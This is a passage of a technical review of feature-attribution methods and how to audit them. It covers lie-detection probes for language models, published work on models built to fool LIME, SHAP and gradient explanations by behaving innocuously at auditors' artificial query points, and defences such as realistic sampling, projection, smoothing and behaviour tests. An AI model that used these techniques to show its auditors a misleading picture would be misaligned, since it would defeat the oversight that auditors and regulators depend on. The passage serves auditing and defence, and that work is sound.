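When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, it performed well on each, including sycophantic lies. Azizian and colleagues also combined tasks but left out the one they tested on, and performance dropped substantially. These results are compatible because a single direction can cover many kinds of falsehood when the training data include them all, yet still fail on a new kind. To show that a probe detects lying in general, researchers need to test it on kinds of lies absent from its training data.

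*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses even broader data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with follow-up questions added, so their number overstates the variety. Broad data also need correct labels. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that some models trained to lie for such tests may not hold the beliefs their answers supposedly contradict. If a model believes its false answer, the answer is a mistake rather than a lie, and a lie detector is correct not to flag it.

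## Checking a model that may have been built to mislead the explanation

The mismatches described so far were accidental. Probes failed on new kinds of lie because their training data did not cover them, and LIME queried impossible homes because its sampler ignores correlations. But a company with something to hide can create a mismatch on purpose. Most explanation methods query a model at artificial points, so the company can build a model that behaves differently at those points than on real inputs. The explanation may then accurately describe the model's behaviour at the artificial points without showing how it treats real customers.

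An auditor, such as a regulator checking a lender, sees only the model's answers to queries or, at most, its weights. Answers to artificial inputs may not show how the model treats real cases.

### What LIME and SHAP reported

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, measured how badly this can mislead the two methods. They started with models that decided purely by a sensitive feature, then made versions that behaved innocuously at artificial points. They used three datasets: COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants), Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). The table shows how often the sensitive feature was no longer ranked first in the explanation of a held-out case, and how often the manipulated model agreed with the openly biased original on real cases.

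| Dataset and sensitive feature | Lost first place, LIME | Lost first place, SHAP | Agreement, LIME version | Agreement, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime, share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit, gender | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

In one COMPAS case, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and an unrelated column zero before the model was manipulated. For the manipulated model, it gave race zero and the unrelated column 0.42.

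SHAP was harder to mislead. When the harmless behaviour depended on two unrelated columns instead of one, the sensitive feature lost first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. In Communities and Crime, the model built to mislead SHAP also made a different prediction from the original model for a quarter of real communities, so it did not preserve all of the bias it was meant to hide.

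These results depend on how well a model can distinguish artificial points from real ones. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of artificial points the model flags with the share of flagged points that are artificial, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On COMPAS, LIME's explanations became very misleading above an F1 score of about 0.8. SHAP's began to deteriorate at about 0.45, but gradually. The auditor therefore aims to sample points that are hard to distinguish from real cases.

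### Why changing the width did not help

Changing the kernel width may not help to check a suspicious LIME explanation. When Slack and colleagues varied the width on COMPAS from 0.15√M to 0.95√M, the manipulation was equally effective throughout. Here M is the number of features, and the default width is 0.75√M.

LIME, as they ran it, adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each standardised feature. With nine continuous features, the weighted samples would have a standard deviation of about 0.94 at the largest of these widths and 0.41 at the smallest. Race remains hidden even though the neighbourhood shrinks by more than half.

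The kernel only changes how much the model's answer at each sampled point counts. If those answers all follow a rule that ignores race, any weighting of them gives race a score near zero. Sampling closer to the case doesn't make the points realistic either, because a little noise might change a 0 to 0.1 in a column that is 0 or 1 for every real defendant.

The mismatch is in the distribution of the sampled points, so changing the width cannot fix it. Agreement across many widths could even make the false explanation look more trustworthy. Slack and colleagues saw the same robustness when they changed LIME's distance measure or the number of typical records that SHAP used as replacements.

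### Gradients in directions the data never take

Gradients don't require artificial points, but they have a similar weakness. If x₂ is zero in every real case, the models x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ make identical predictions on those cases, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 10). The second gradient makes x₂ look more important than x₁, although x₂ has never affected a real prediction.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, generalise this to curved data manifolds. Let D be the number of input features and d the number of independent directions in which real data vary. They prove that for any smooth classifier and any target explanation, another classifier exists that matches the original on all real data and whose gradient is close to the target. With scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5,

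mean squared difference from the target ≤ d/D

For 784-pixel images that vary in 15 independent directions, the bound is about 0.02. Two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly over that range would differ by about 0.17. Real data determine the gradient only along the d directions of the manifold, so in high dimensions most of the gradient is free to vary.

Anders and colleagues manipulated image classifiers so that their explanations all resembled the number 42, whatever the picture showed. The manipulation changed accuracy by only about 0.2%. The same manipulated classifier produced misleading explanations under the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

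Their remedy is to project the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary and discard the rest. In the example with x₂, the only such direction is x₁, so both gradients become (1, 0).

In a second example, a lender's model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The data also contain tax paid, which is always 40% of income. A manipulated model has weights of 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. For real applicants, income and tax together still contribute 400.1 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 0.1 per unit of income, so every decision stays the same, but gender looks negligible beside the other two weights. Projection gives both models the same scores: 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax.

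Gender ranks first again, but tax now gets some credit even in the original model, which does not use it. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to an unused feature when it duplicated one the model used.

The discarded part of the gradient also describes how the model behaves. If the government cut the tax rate to 38%, the manipulated model's combined weight on income would rise from 0.1 to 20.1, while the original's would stay at 0.1. A projected explanation describes how a model treats people like those in the data, so an auditor who expects conditions to change should also look at the unprojected gradient.

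### Manipulated inputs

Someone can also make an explanation misleading by altering the input, without changing the model. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely visible changes to photographs that kept a network's output almost constant but produced an explanation of their choosing. An image of a dog, for example, could produce the explanation map of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, and the predicted class never changed.

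They trace the problem to curvature. Consider all the inputs that give the network the same output. They form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way. For a gradient scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

change in explanation ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface

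A step of 0.01 turns the gradient by 0.6° on a surface that bends like a circle of radius 1, and by 57° on one that bends like a circle of radius 0.01. The distance in the formula is measured along the surface, so it may be much longer than the straight-line distance between two images that look alike.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The kink at zero makes the curvature unbounded. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each unit with a smooth version when computing the explanation:

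softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx))

A smaller β gives a gentler bend, and the maximum change in the explanation is proportional to β. In experiments, a β of about 1 recovered the original explanations well. The network still uses its ordinary units to make predictions.

Raising the noise level in SmoothGrad had a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and replacing the units are equivalent for a network with one layer and a particular noise distribution. Replacing the units takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, and it typically uses 10 to 50 copies. Both methods remained much harder to mislead than the plain gradient when the person altering the image knew about the smoothing.

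A wider neighbourhood helps here because the false explanation depends on fine local detail. It would not help with the model x₁ + 10x₂, whose gradient is (1, 10) everywhere. Averaging that gradient over noisy copies of the input returns (1, 10) at any noise level. Smoothing an explanation therefore corrects for sharp curvature but not for directions absent from the data.

### Sampling more realistic points

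Slack and colleagues' results suggest replacing LIME's noise with points that resemble real records. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020), Saito, Capel and colleagues trained a generative model on each of the three datasets to produce LIME's samples. A second network filtered out samples that looked unrealistic. The table shows how often the sensitive feature ranked first in the explanation of a manipulated model. The last column gives the results when the model's builder had access to the auditor's generator.

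| Dataset | Ordinary LIME | Realistic samples | Realistic samples, builder has the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German Credit | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

The last row understates how much realistic sampling helped on Communities and Crime, which has 100 features. The sensitive feature reached the top ten in 84% of cases with realistic samples, compared with 9% with ordinary LIME, about what chance would give. Realistic sampling therefore revealed that the feature mattered, although LIME usually ranked another feature above it. An auditor who checked only the top-ranked feature would miss most of the improvement.

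In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) compared three generators and let the builders of the manipulated models use the same ones. A generator based on random trees worked best overall. It made LIME considerably more reliable on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. They suggest this is because the columns in that dataset depend on one another too strictly. For instance, population shares have to add up to one, and a generator that breaks this rule even slightly produces points that are recognisable as artificial. Another generator, a neural network called a variational autoencoder, made LIME easier to mislead than before, probably because its settings were poor.

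SHAP benefited less than LIME, possibly because mixing values from a realistic record with values from the case being explained can still produce an unrealistic record. IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling, was already quite robust without a generator.

Better sampling can also change the explanations of models that were not built to mislead. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found considerable changes for LIME but very small ones for SHAP and IME. Saito and colleagues measured how well the features LIME highlights predict the model's output for similar cases, and the results were about equal with and without their generator. These findings are compatible, because two explanations can differ and still be equally predictive.

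Neighbourhood SHAP favours replacement values close to the case being explained, so it can produce realistic points without training a generator. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested it on a manipulated COMPAS model, using ten randomly chosen people. The unrelated column that had misled ordinary SHAP had no effect, and race received a larger share of the total score.

Neighbourhood SHAP and LIME's kernel both reweight outputs the model has already produced, but their results differ because they have different points to reweight. Neighbourhood SHAP combines real records, and a combination of two similar records is often realistic. Some of the outputs therefore show the model's real behaviour, and a narrower neighbourhood gives them more weight. LIME's noise produces unrealistic points at every distance, so there may be no such outputs to give more weight to.

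### Testing for two kinds of behaviour

An auditor can also look for the manipulation itself. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compare a model's answers on real records with its answers at the explainer's points. The auditor collects reference records independently and asks the model to label them. For any new point, the test finds the nearest reference records and computes

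score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the typical distance to neighbours with the same label as the point, and d_other is the distance to those with a different label. Suppose the model labels a point "good customer", but the nearby good customers are 3 units away and the bad ones only 1 unit away. The score is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, which means that the label is unusual for that region. If scores are much lower at the explainer's points than on real records, the model may be treating the two differently.

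The size of this gap was as follows across the three datasets.

| Explainer | Gap, no manipulation | Gap, manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

For SHAP, any cutoff between 0 and 0.12 separates the two groups, so an auditor would have some room for error in choosing one. For LIME, the cutoff has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, and Carmichael and Scheirer found that range only after seeing the results. LIME's points are so far from real data that an unmanipulated model also gives unusual answers there. The experiment had only three unmanipulated models per explainer, too few to establish how often the test would wrongly flag one.

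The auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation, by discarding points with unusually low scores and drawing new ones until there are enough. On COMPAS, Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well LIME's ranking matched the features the model really used. The rank correlation was 0.31 with no manipulation, 0.10 for one of the manipulated models and 0.31 after filtering.

The method needs only the model's final decisions, not its probabilities or gradients. It performed almost as well with a tenth of the available reference records. Its result became consistent only with more than about 1,000 artificial points per dataset run, which could be expensive if each query costs money. The manipulated models followed Slack and colleagues' design, so the results don't show how the test would perform against a builder who had prepared for the test.

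### Combining LIME and SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply the LIME and SHAP scores for each feature to try to exploit the two methods' different weaknesses. On COMPAS, the combined method was accurate in more than 80% of cases until the manipulated model's detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75, after which accuracy declined gradually. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the combination against a model designed to mislead it, so the comparison with LIME and SHAP is uneven.

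Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores is also an odd way to check for manipulation. Slack and colleagues found that models designed to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP. For such a model, LIME's score for race may be close to zero while SHAP's is high, which makes their product close to zero. An auditor who looked at the two scores separately would see the disagreement. Honest methods often disagree as well, so the disagreement would be a reason to investigate, not proof of manipulation.

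### What each defence requires

| Defence | What it changes | Main cost | Does the auditor need to know the data distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic sampling | the points sent to the model | training a generator; LIME's honest explanations may change | yes, from representative records |
| Neighbourhood SHAP | the weights on replacement values | noisier scores and a width to choose | yes, from records similar to the case |
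| Projection | the gradient, by removing directions absent from the data | access to gradients and an estimate of the manifold | yes, in detail around each case |
| Smoothing | the network's kinks, or the region averaged over | access to the network; loss of fine detail | no |
| Behaviour test | nothing, or the set of points kept | extra queries and a cutoff to choose | yes, from independent records |
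| SHLIME | the final scores | running two methods; a product that is hard to interpret | no more than LIME and SHAP already require |

Projection can require the most computation. For simple images, Anders and colleagues estimated the manifold's directions from each image's nearest neighbours. For the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs, they had to train another network, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They expect larger image collections to be even harder.

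The defences aimed at unrealistic points all rely on the auditor's idea of what real data look like. A company that supplies the reference records could influence the result by choosing which ones to share. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that inspectors should have a legal right to the training data of sensitive models. Carmichael and Scheirer's independent records reduce the dependence on the company, provided they represent the people the model judges. Expert knowledge can partly replace records. CLIME, a version of LIME that Carmichael and Scheirer describe, uses a specialist's rules to exclude impossible cases, but it works only with discrete data.

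A simpler check, also using representative records, is to count the model's decisions by group. This would have exposed the bias in Slack and colleagues' models without any explanation method, because the original models decided entirely by the sensitive feature and the versions built to mislead LIME made the same decisions on every held-out case. The count is less informative when bias is subtle, because groups can also differ in income, criminal history or other features that the model uses.

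Equal outcomes don't show that a model reasons fairly either. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both receive loans, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt. They argue that explanations computed after training are structurally incapable of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair, and they cite Anders and colleagues' result as proof that no such method based on axioms can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. But Anders and colleagues' theorem covers only gradients and two related methods, and their paper also shows that projection removes the freedom the theorem identifies.

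Their caution about certification is still reasonable, because each defence was tested against only a few kinds of manipulation. Evidence of bias is easier to obtain than evidence of fairness, since, as Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out, even a few explanations that reveal the sensitive feature could be enough to raise an alarm. The auditor would first need to know how often the procedure flags models that don't use the feature, because realistic samples preserve correlations between features and can make it hard to separate gender from income.

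## Testing whether a result depends on the neighbourhood

To find out whether a different neighbourhood would have reversed an attribution, the researcher has to change the neighbourhood and run the method again. A difference between two neighbourhood widths means little until the researcher knows how much the scores vary between runs with identical settings, so the researcher should measure that variation first.

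### Seven checks in order

| Check | What a failure means | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the cases and changes the claim covers | the claim is too vague to test | whether the method sampled those changes |
| 2. Repeat with new random seeds | the estimate needs more samples | whether the samples came from the right neighbourhood |
| 3. Sweep the width | the model behaves differently at different scales, or too few samples count at some widths | whether the kind of change matters |
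| 4. Change the distribution | the result depends on which features change together, or on what replaces them | whether both distributions include the same unrealistic points |
| 5. Measure distance from real data | the score may rest on extrapolation | whether the measure overlooks an unrealistic combination |
| 6. Test the surrogate on fresh samples from the claim's neighbourhood | the simple formula does not describe the model there | how to divide credit between features that move together |
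| 7. Run a case with a known answer | the procedure is unreliable on cases of that kind | whether the real case is of that kind |

The first step is to write down the neighbourhood the claim is about, because a researcher who has already seen the scores can usually find a neighbourhood that suits them. This step takes no computation.

An explanation that stays the same in every run can still depend on the neighbourhood. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, explained classifiers that look for attacks in network traffic. Real traffic records obey rules that ordinary LIME samples can break. For example, a maximum cannot be smaller than a minimum, and TCP flags are zero for non-TCP traffic. In six of 12 combinations of model and dataset, ordinary LIME picked the same top features in every run.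 With samples repaired to follow the rules, the average overlap between runs in those six cases fell to 0.575, where 1 is perfect. The repaired version also drew its samples differently, so the drop can't be attributed to the repair alone. Both changes affect how LIME builds the neighbourhood, so the perfect score depended on the neighbourhood.

Some researchers test stability by altering the input slightly instead of changing the seed, but this test has its own neighbourhood. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise of up to ±0.05 to an image's pixels, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At ±0.06 it misclassified 85%. An explanation should change when the prediction does, so an attribution method can fail this test because the network is unstable. Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing explanations only between inputs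 that are close together and get similar scores for the predicted class. This removes much of the effect of the network's instability, but a model can reach the same score using different features, in which case a good explanation should still change.

Two methods may disagree only because they used different distributions. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, comparing their reference distributions, and estimating each method's approximation error. They count the disagreement as substantive only if all of these match.

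The simplest measure of the samples' distance from real data is the share that break a known rule. If no such rules are known, the researcher can train a classifier to distinguish the samples from real records, as Ghalebikesabi and colleagues did for Neighbourhood SHAP.

Sarpong and Commey point to a test by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which the correct answer is known. The researcher plants a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always accompanies one label, verifies that the trained model uses it, and checks whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. Without the verification, a low rank could mean that the model never learned the shortcut. Finding a planted word is weak evidence that the method can detect other kinds of reliance, such as reliance on word order.

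### A worked audit

Consider the model

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 0.3 sin(10x₁) + 2(x₁ − x₂)

at the origin, and suppose that x₁ = x₂ in every real case. The first two terms are the rise with a ripple from the section on width. The last term is zero for all real data.

An analyst adds independent Gaussian noise of width 0.5 to the two features and fits a linear model. The coefficients are 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, so the analyst concludes that, near this case, x₁ raises the output and x₂ lowers it.

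An analyst who makes a claim about what happens "near this case" needs to specify how near. For example, the analyst might mean real cases that differ from this one by about 0.05, in which both features change together.

**Seeds.** With 1,000 samples, each coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs. Sampling error is therefore not a concern.

**Width and distribution.** With Gaussian changes, each coefficient is the average gradient over the neighbourhood. If the features change independently with width h, the coefficients are 3 − 3exp(−50h²) for x₁ and −2 for x₂. If they change jointly, we set both to t. The last term then vanishes, and the function reduces to the one-feature example, with slope 1 − 3exp(−50h²).

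| Width | Independent changes: x₁ | Independent changes: x₂ | Sum of the two | Joint changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | −2 | −1.65 | −1.65 |
| 0.148 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

A sweep with independent changes alone would have missed the reversal, because the effect of x₁ stays positive and the effect of x₂ stays negative at every width. Only their sum, which is how the output responds when both features move together, changes sign with the width. It is negative for the small changes in the analyst's claim.

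The split between the features comes instead from the model's predictions at unrealistic points. If we replace the 2 in the model with any number c, all predictions for real cases stay the same, but the coefficients at width 0.5 become 1 + c and −c. They are (1, 0) for c = 0, (3, −2) for c = 2 and (−4, 5) for c = −5. Like the earlier models x₁ and 11x₁ − 10x₂, these models differ only at unrealistic points.

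Real cases lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Samples that vary x₁ and x₂ independently typically lie about one neighbourhood width away from it, so the distance check fails at a width of 0.05 as well as at 0.5. Narrowing the neighbourhood brings the samples closer to the line but leaves the coefficient of x₂ at −2.

The analyst's line has an R² of 0.99 on new samples from the neighbourhood it was fitted in. Its R² is −1.5 on real cases at width 0.05, which is worse than predicting the same average output for every case. The line fitted at width 0.05 has an R² of 0.97 on those cases, but any pair of coefficients that adds up to −1.65 would give the same R². The test can therefore reveal a wrong width, but not an arbitrary split between the two coefficients.

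Setting c = 0 gives a case with a known answer, because the formula then does not contain x₂. Independent changes correctly give x₂ zero. Joint changes cannot separate the features for any c, and a small ridge penalty would split the −1.65 evenly, giving x₂ about −0.82 even when the formula does not contain it. The choice between independent and joint changes depends on the question, as does the choice between marginal and conditional draws.

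### Removing features to score an attribution

A common way to judge an attribution is to remove the features it ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. This test can share the attribution's fault, because removing a feature can also create an unrealistic input. In the audit's real case (0.5, 0.5), the analyst's coefficient of −2 implies that setting x₂ to zero will raise the output by 1. The output rises from 0.79 to 1.79, as predicted, so the attribution passes. But the test point (0.5, 0) is as unrealistic as the points that produced the −2. An attribution that split the wide trend evenly, with 0.5 for each feature, would fail because it implies a fall of 0.25.

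El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove more generally that if a score depends on the model's output at even one point that breaks the rules, the model's behaviour on valid cases does not determine the score. They also replaced top-ranked features with their mean values and correlated the attributions with the resulting changes in output. This correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons between ordinary and rule-following LIME. For neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07. Replacing features with means can also break the rules, so these results do not establish which version of LIME is better.

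A high score can also come from computations the model did not use for the original image. Image researchers often use an insertion test, which starts from a blank image, adds pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the model's confidence rises. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised importance maps directly for this test. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, their maps scored 0.849, while the best established method in their comparison scored 0.566.

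They then identified the internal channels that supported the prediction on the complete image, switched them off and repeated the test. The optimised maps kept 82% of their score, while maps from the established methods shown alongside them kept 38% to 46%. The optimisation also made an all-black image produce a requested class in at least 92.8% of attempts on the convolutional networks tested.

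These results show what can score well on the insertion test, but they do not show that ordinary attributions get their scores the same way. Zhang and McMillan recommend reporting a check such as the channel test or the black-image test alongside insertion scores. The channel test also has a replacement problem, because setting channels to zero may create unnatural activations. A similar test on a vision transformer did not distinguish the optimised maps from those produced by two established methods.

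### ROAR and its successors

Removal scores for images also mix the effect of lost information with missingness bias, the model's reaction to unnatural gaps. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replaces the top-ranked share with the mean colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The attribution method scores better the more accuracy falls.

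When 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images were removed at random, the original network's accuracy was 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% for complete images. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues also generated data in which they knew that only four of the 16 features were informative, and tested a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

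On three image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random rankings. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests new networks instead of the one that produced the attribution. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that it therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. In the audit, x₁ and x₂ contain the same information, so a model retrained without one of them would lose no accuracy, and ROAR could not show which one the original model used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the redundancy problem. They suggest removing features in stages, since accuracy should drop sharply once a whole redundant group is gone. This can reveal the group, but not which of its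 features the original model relied on.

Retrained networks may also learn from where pixels are missing, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. For example, if a method always outlines the bird in a photograph, the outline could help a new network recognise the species even with every pixel inside it removed.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that an attribution can improve its ROAR score while losing all information about the model. Suppose the label equals the first of two random bits, and an attribution marks whichever bit a given model uses. If half the models use the wrong bit, removing the marked bit removes the useful one only half the time, and a retrained classifier can still reach 75% accuracy. An attribution that always marks the first bit, regardless of the model, lowers accuracy to 50% and so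 gets a better ROAR score.

They found a similar effect on three image datasets. Blurring the attribution maps, without using the model, improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring cannot add information, but it might legitimately improve a map by removing noise, so this evidence is only suggestive. Their comparison of two uninformative masks avoids that ambiguity. A network retrained on bird photographs reached 71% accuracy when half of each image was removed as scattered random pixels, but 28% when half was removed as one random rectangle. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps when the pixels removed form solid regions. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects, so some of that success may come from the shape of the removed regions.

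No single test has replaced ROAR. ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, fills each gap using the surrounding pixels so that the gap's shape is harder to detect. Blurring the attribution maps still improved their ROAD scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons. F-Fidelity, from 2025, fine-tunes the model on inputs with random gaps that do not depend on the attribution. This prevents the model from learning one method's gaps, but the test still evaluates the fine-tuned model instead of the original. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's blurriness alongside its score. Random masks with the same shape as the attribution's mask would be another useful control.

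### Flagging unusual activations

An automatic warning about unrealistic patches would be valuable. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. One of its tools adapts Grant and colleagues' work on divergence. It fits a Gaussian to each component's natural activations, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far a patched activation a lies from them:

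D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance. By default, the tool flags an activation if D is above 2.

That threshold makes sense for a single number, because about 95% of Gaussian values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. With d dimensions, D² is the sum of d squared standardised deviations and averages d, so a typical activation lies about √d standard deviations from the mean.

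| Dimensions | Typical distance of a natural activation | Share of natural activations with D above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 95% |
| 4,096 | 64 | practically all |

The Skywork reward model that Nadaf studied has 4,096 dimensions. Neither Nadaf's paper nor the software's PyPI page, *reward-lens*, describes a correction for dimension. If used as the paper describes, the default would flag almost every natural activation along with the patched ones.

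The tool's other outputs depend on the flag. It labels a flagged patch "harmless" if its effect is below 10% of the original difference in reward, and "pernicious" otherwise. If it flags every patch, the label depends only on effect size, so every component with a substantial effect counts as pernicious. The reliability score is 1 minus the pernicious share of components. With 64 components, 20 substantial effects would then push the score below 0.7, the threshold for a warning about the whole run, even if every patch were realistic.

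A working flag would have been useful in Nadaf's experiments. On one pair of responses, patching the model's first MLP layer changed the reward by 30.3, although the average difference between preferred and rejected responses in that category was only 6.4. Nadaf's explanation is that later layers cannot compensate for damage to early ones. Another possibility is that the patch created an unnatural mixture. The library copies activations by position between two responses with different words, so an early layer can receive information about a word that is not at that position.

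The remedy is to calibrate the threshold by computing D for natural activations that were not used to fit the Gaussian, then flagging patches whose D is above, say, the 99th percentile of those values. For an ideal Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, that percentile is about 65.6. Fitting Σ in that many dimensions also takes more than 4,096 examples, because with fewer, Σ has no inverse unless the software adds a correction. Nadaf's evaluation used about 695 pairs per model, or 1,390 responses.

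Even a calibrated distance can miss a large change along one direction. Moving an activation ten standard deviations along one direction raises D only from 64 to about 64.8, which is within the natural range. For a patch along one direction, researchers should therefore also use the measure recommended for steering, which is the distance along that direction in units of its natural spread. Some divergence is harmless, so they should retest a flagged result with another replacement rather than reject it automatically.

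### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 checklist for feature attribution has ten items. Three define the question: the model and output being explained, the features and any processing of the displayed scores, and the baseline or reference distribution. Four describe the method: how it treats absent features or perturbs the input, how it samples, which mathematical properties it satisfies, and its approximation error and random seeds. The last three cover evidence: a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes that apply.

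A typical sanity check randomises the model's weights and checks whether the attribution changes. Sarpong and Commey note that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. The analyst's attribution of (3, −2) would pass, because both numbers depend on the model.

The checklist would make most results reproducible, but they can still describe the wrong neighbourhood. In one of the checklist's examples, a credit model's report lists 1,000 training records as the reference distribution and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It omits which applicants the explanation should describe and whether the scores change when the two features vary together. It also includes a faithfulness score based on Gaussian noise, which could break the same correlation if the noise is independent for each feature.

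A report should therefore add the neighbourhood the claim applies to, the results at other widths and under another plausible distribution, and the distance of the samples from real data. The checklist does not cover methods that work on a model's internals, but the same additions apply to them. For patching, the report should give the source of the replacement and the direction of the patch. For steering, it should give the length of the added vector relative to the activation and to the natural spread of activations along that vector's direction. For a probe, it should describe the training data and give results on kinds of data the probe was not trained on.

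The audited model's report could fit in a short table.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | real cases within about 0.05 of the origin |
| Samples | 1,000 Gaussian changes of width 0.05, with both features changed together |
| Result | −1.65 per unit, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 between runs |
| Other widths | 0 at 0.148 and +1 at 0.5 |
| Other distribution | independent changes give 0.35 for x₁ and −2 for x₂ |
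| Distance from real data | zero for joint changes; typically 0.05 for independent ones |
| Fit on fresh samples | R² of 0.97 |
| Not established | how much of the joint effect belongs to each feature |

The analyst could write: "As the two features rise together, the output falls among real cases close to this one but rises over changes about ten times as large. We cannot tell from the data which feature is responsible."
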